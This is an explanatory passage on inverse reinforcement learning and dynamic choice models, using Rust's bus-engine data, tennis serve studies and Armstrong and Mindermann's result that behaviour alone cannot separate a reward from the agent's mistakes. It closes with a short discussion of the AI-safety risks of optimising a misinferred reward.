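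A network or a formula gives a reward for every state, including those the agent never visited. Rust's data had very few observations above 300,000 miles. With a cubic cost function, the estimated replacement rate rose sharply beyond that point, and with a quadratic one it fell after 350,000 miles, though the two fitted the data about equally well. Rust showed the curves to Zurcher, whose decisions he was modeling, and Zurcher picked those from the linear and square-root cost functions, which level off at 7% or 8% a month. Most analysts can't ask the agent, but they can count the observations in each part of the state space and check whether a different functional form changes the answer.

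**Probabilities near zero.** The sensitivity of the running cost to p(new) is 0.9/p(new), which is 9 when owners replace 10% of new machines and 90 when they replace 1%. At 1%, a record with 526 decisions about new machines would contain about five replacements, and one extra replacement entered by mistake would change the estimated cost by 0.16. The standard error would be about 0.4. When an estimate rests on so few events, the analyst should report how many there were, or use a reference action that agents take more often.

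Kang and colleagues also compared how well the methods imitate an expert in three control tasks. Behavioural cloning generally did about as well as their own method. With seven demonstrations of a simulated moon landing, it scored 106% of the expert's average, while their method scored 101%. But in the bus simulation, the rewards that behavioural cloning recovered were wrong by at least 46%, because choices alone leave one number per state undetermined.

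The same problem can arise in a fully specified model. For the newer buses, Rust's forward-looking and myopic models differ in log-likelihood by only 2.4, although they imply very different running costs. When he used estimates for the 1975 buses to predict demand for new engines, the two models agreed at the actual price but diverged at every other price, because demand in the myopic model responded much more strongly to price. Engine prices had hardly varied during the study, so he could not test either prediction directly against the data.

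An analyst can test the estimation procedure by simulating choices from a known reward, as many as in the real record, and checking whether the procedure recovers that reward. This would reveal an unstable algorithm or a sample that is too small. It would not show whether the real agent satisfies the model's assumptions, because the simulated agent satisfies them by construction.

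## Judging the result when the agent errs or holds wrong beliefs

Every calculation since the first Bellman equation assumes that the agent maximises, discounts exponentially (by the same β each period) and knows the true transition probabilities. Economists call the assumption about transition probabilities rational expectations. Rawat and Rust call it a strong identifying assumption, because it lets the analyst estimate the transition probabilities from the data and then treat the agent's beliefs as known.

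Rawat and Rust warn that the temporal-difference and min-max methods still assume rational expectations, even though they never estimate transition probabilities and no belief appears in their formulas. These methods average the value of the next state over the recorded transitions, so the average reflects how often machines actually wore out. If owners expected something else when they chose, the record of wear doesn't show it.

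### Owners who expect too much wear

Suppose owners believe that a new machine, if kept, wears out with probability b. If replacing a machine is worth 0, then V(new) = 23.03 and V(worn) = 21.42 whatever b is, because everyone knows that a replacement gives a new machine. The reward for keeping a new machine is then

r(new, keep) = log 0.9 + V(new) − 0.9 [ (1 − b) V(new) + b V(worn) ] = 2.197 + 1.448b.

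The true chance of wear is 0.5, and an analyst who assumes that owners know this reports a reward of 2.921. If owners actually think that a kept machine always wears out, the correct reward is 3.646. In that case the analyst has underestimated how much owners like running a new machine, because those who keep one expect it to wear out. Both rewards fit the recorded shares perfectly, as does the reward for any other belief b.

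The error is β times the difference between the true expected next-state value and the one the agent expects. Here it is 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.61, or about 0.72. It would be zero if new and worn machines were equally valuable, because a wrong belief about wear would then not change the expected value.

The table compares the analyst's forecasts with what these owners would do. Each pair gives the replacement rates for new and worn machines. In the rows with a subsidy, owners keep their mistaken belief.

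| Change | Analyst's forecast | Owners' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Owners learn the true rate of wear | 10%, 50% | 6.7%, 64.2% |
| New machines really do start to wear out every time | 12.8%, 39.1% | 10%, 50% |
| Subsidy of 0.5 for one period | 15.5%, 62.2% | 15.5%, 62.2% |
| Permanent subsidy of 0.5 | 14.3%, 57.6% | 13.8%, 58.9% |

The news about wear makes a new machine more attractive, so owners of worn machines replace them more often. The analyst predicts no response, because the model assumes owners already know about the wear. When the wear itself changes, owners don't respond, because they already expected that much wear, but the analyst predicts that they will. The forecasts for the subsidies are much more accurate, so a successful subsidy forecast is weak evidence that the agent's beliefs are correct.

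This mistake might not last, because an owner with many machines would notice that half of the new ones survive. Wrong beliefs should persist longer when they concern rare events, or actions the agent seldom tries because it expects them to go badly.

Beliefs can also change the apparent sign of a reward. In the earlier example of serialised fiction, a cliffhanger had a value of 3.00, the next episode had a value of 1.61, and the inferred reward for reading on was 1.04. Suppose readers at the cliffhanger wrongly expect the next episode to be just as gripping. Their reward for reading on is then log 0.6 + 3.00 − 0.9 × 3.00 = −0.21. They pay because of this expectation, but an analyst who assumes their beliefs are accurate would conclude that they enjoy reading on.

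One remedy is to ask owners how much wear they expect and use the answer as b in the formula. Another is to tell them the actual wear and observe their new choices. If they believe it, their replacement rates become 6.7% and 64.2%, which imply a value gap of log(0.642/0.067) = 2.26. The ordinary calculation then gives 2.63 + 0.45 × 2.26 = 3.65 for keeping a new machine, which is correct apart from rounding.

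### Tennis serves and a known reward

An analyst who already knows the reward can instead infer beliefs from choices. Sport offers good cases because players presumably want to win. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen, Rust et al., 2024) applies this idea to the serves of Federer, Nadal, Djokovic and other leading professionals.

In their model, a server gets 1 for winning a service game (the series of points in which the same player serves) and 0 for losing it. Each serve goes to the receiver's left, right or body. The state consists of the score, whether this is a first or second serve, and the directions of the last two first serves. Transitions depend on how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely the server is to then win the rally. The main analysis covers ten pairings of server and receiver on hard courts, typically with 100 to 200 service games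 each.

Anderson and colleagues first tested whether the servers chose well. If a server varies his direction optimally, each direction he uses must give the same chance of winning the game, because otherwise he would gain by using the better one more often. A cautious version of their test, which compares the directions at six scores, rejected equal chances at the 5% level for six of the ten pairings. Small advantages on each point add up over a game, so a server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62.3% of games. Anderson and colleagues calculate that Nadal could raise his share of service games won against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% if Djokovic kept playing as before. They don't advise players to try this, because a receiver would eventually learn the pattern.

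Anderson and colleagues fitted three models with Gumbel shocks to find out why the servers fell short. The server maximises his chance of winning the whole game in one model, the current point in another, and only the current serve in the third. In each, the estimated probabilities of success represent the server's beliefs. The whole-game model nearly always failed, because it could explain the serves only by making servers more pessimistic than their results justified. The point-by-point model usually fitted best. Under the beliefs it implied, the servers' choices were close to optimal, and planning for the whole game would have gained them almost nothing. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the servers' mistakes came mainly from wrong beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths rather than from an inability to optimise.

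That conclusion is plausible but less certain than it sounds. Each of the three models uses a single set of probabilities to explain both where a player served and what happened afterwards. For Federer serving to Nadal, Nadal serving to Federer, and Federer serving to Djokovic, the point-by-point model fits about as well as an unrestricted model of serves and outcomes, with p-values of 0.57, 0.99 and 0.30. The data for these pairings are therefore also consistent with servers who have accurate beliefs but think one point at a time. The assumed reward could also be wrong, because a server might keep the receiver guessing for the sake of later games instead of maximising his chance of winning the current one.

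Researchers also disagree about whether the players err at all. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) analysed nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were very close to those of optimal play. Anderson and colleagues attribute the difference in findings largely to the directions of previous serves, which earlier tests ignored. When they leave these out, they reject equal chances of winning the point for only two of the ten pairings.

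Rawat and Rust cite laboratory experiments in which Mu and colleagues also traced poor choices to beliefs, in this case beliefs that depart from Bayes' rule. Rawat and Rust add that economists and computer scientists have done little work on how to tell, when the reward is unknown, wrong beliefs from an inability to optimise.

### Planning errors that look like preferences

Agents with accurate beliefs may still plan badly. Suppose owners are present-biased, so that they multiply all payoffs after the current period by an extra 0.7, but expect to be patient from next period on. If a replacement costs 2, the recorded shares imply that a worn machine costs these owners 0.99 per period to run. An analyst who assumes exponential discounting infers 0.55. The owners delay replacement because they pay now and benefit later, and the analyst takes the delay as evidence that worn machines cost less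 to run than they do.

An analyst who suspects present bias can add it to the model, but the agent may make many other kinds of error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without assuming anything about how the agent plans. They represent the agent by two unknowns, a reward and a planner. The planner is a function that maps a reward to a policy, so it contains all the agent's rationality and biases. The observer knows the policy exactly and has to find a planner and a reward that produce it.

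Any reward will do. For a given policy, there is always a planner that returns that policy whatever reward it receives, and this planner fits the behaviour when paired with any reward at all. If an owner keeps new machines and replaces worn ones, for example, all of these pairs fit:

| How the owner plans | What the owner wants |
|---|---|
| Looks ahead and picks the best plan | Low running and replacement costs |
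| Looks ahead and picks the worst plan | High running and replacement costs |
| Keeps new machines and replaces worn ones out of habit | Nothing |
| Considers only the current period | To keep new machines and replace worn ones, for their own sake |

Random choices don't help, because an owner whose rewards all have the opposite sign, and who applies the softmax rule to the negative of each action value, also replaces 10% of new machines and 50% of worn ones. A second environment helped against potential shaping, but it doesn't help here, because the habit in the third row can include whatever the owner does in that environment.

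Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show how much harm this ambiguity could do. The regret of a policy is the value lost by following it instead of the best one. A policy's regret under a reward R, plus its regret under −R, equals the gap between the best and worst attainable values under R, so one of the two regrets must be at least half that gap. If a machine acting for a person can't tell whether the person wants R or −R, it can't rule out losing half of the most it could lose.

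### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right pair

When several theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They show that the habit pair and the current-period pair are always among the simplest pairs that fit.

Any planner and reward that together fit the behaviour already contain a description of the policy, since running the planner on the reward produces it. The habit pair uses that description as the planner and sets the reward to zero, which takes only a few more lines of code. The shortest program for an owner's behaviour may well work by adding up costs and looking ahead, but its length doesn't show which part of it represents what the owner wants. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds only a few lines, so the correct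 pair and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

These results depend on the programming language. In a contrived language, a single character could stand for the correct pair, and the theorems exclude such cases by requiring a language in which the conversions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their main argument is that a reasonable account of human bias has to be very detailed. In one experiment, the amount people would pay for goods changed when they thought about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to give the size of such effects for each person and product. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and the same person's answer may change with the wording of the question.

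The conjecture matters less than it might seem. Even if the reasonable pair were as simple as the habit pair, we could not use simplicity to choose between them, or between the reasonable pair and its opposite.

### Assumptions about planning, and data to support them

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorems apply to people as well as to computers, people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them would let an observer infer the rest from data. The economists' model makes a very strong normative assumption, which is that every departure from the action with the highest value reflects a payoff the observer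 can't see.

Some researchers have relaxed the assumption of rationality one bias at a time. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues, who infer an agent's preferences together with its short-sightedness or hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Rawat and Rust describe a model by Hoiles and colleagues in which attending to the state has a cost, and the analyst recovers both that cost and the reward. Cognitive scientists have modeled people who plan sensibly from false beliefs. These models can correct for the errors they include, but any other error still biases the estimated reward.

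A more general approach is to learn a person's planner from tasks with a known reward, then assume that the person plans the same way in other tasks. The tennis study is an example of the first step. The assumption is harder to defend, since a player who misjudges a serve to the body might still judge correctly how long a machine will last. People's statements about their preferences can also help, but the observer then needs a model of how those statements relate to what people want.

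When the analyst is wrong about which options agents had, the recovered reward is distorted just as it is when agents err. Tran and colleagues note that the data don't show which routes a traveller considered, and that a flexible reward function can fit the effects of unavailable options and faulty records as if they were preferences. If some drivers don't know about a quick back road, an analyst who assumes they do will infer that they dislike it.

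### How much a wrong model distorts the reward

Every model of human behaviour is wrong to some extent, so analysts need to know which errors are tolerable. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate measure the error using a distance between rewards that ignores scale and potential shaping. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

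Some departures are harmless for certain purposes. A wrong shock scale that is the same in every state only changes the units of the reward. Mistakes of any kind can also be harmless if the agent takes its best action in each state more often than any other. An analyst who applies the softmax rule to ordinary action values then infers the highest value for that action, so the inferred reward makes the right policy optimal. But this holds only in the original environment, where the analyst could have found the policy by noting the most common action in each state.

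Small errors about transitions can do much more damage. Suppose keeping a new machine earns 55.9, replacing a new one earns 10, keeping a worn one earns 0 and replacing a worn one costs 90. Owners think a new machine that is kept wears out 51% of the time, but the true figure is 50%. Under their beliefs, keeping and replacing are equally good in every case, so they replace half of all machines, new or worn. An analyst who assumes accurate beliefs can explain this with a reward of zero everywhere, and predicts that owners won't change their behavior when they learn the truth. In fact, owners who learned the truth would replace 35% of new machines and 63% of worn ones.

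This example is a worst case, and assuming that replacement costs the same in both states would rule out its peculiar rewards. In the main example, where that assumption holds, an error of one percentage point in beliefs changes the reward for keeping a new machine by only 0.014. How much wrong beliefs affect the recovered reward therefore depends a good deal on the restriction used to select it.

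### Inferred rewards as objectives for machines

Armstrong and Mindermann are interested in the problem because of AI safety. An AI system that pursues an inferred reward is often meant to do better than the people it observed, so it has to separate what they wanted from their mistakes.

This can go wrong if, for example, the machine owners believe that new machines never wear out. The correct reward for keeping a new machine is then 2.197, but the analyst still reports 2.921. A program that maximises the reported reward, leaving the shocks aside, replaces every worn machine, whereas the best policy under the correct reward is never to replace one. The owners bought replacements only because they overestimated how long these would last, but the program keeps buying them even though it uses the true rate of wear. An owner who starts with a worn machine therefore loses 0.85 out of a possible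 14.48.

If owners make the opposite mistake and think that new machines always wear out, the analyst's reward is wrong by the same amount, but the program does no harm, because under both the reported and the correct reward it is best to keep new machines and replace worn ones. An error in the reward affects what a program does only if it changes which policy is best, whereas almost any error will affect a forecast.

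Rawat and Rust see a similar risk for self-driving cars. If engineers infer a reward from city driving without separating drivers' preferences from how traffic behaves, a car may drive well in the city and badly in the country. They also point out that programs now beat every human at chess and Go, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that people optimise perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Milli and colleagues showing that a system with the wrong model of human rewards can make disastrous decisions with high confidence. They therefore see some value in a system that stays uncertain about how people plan, even though it will learn less from the same behaviour.
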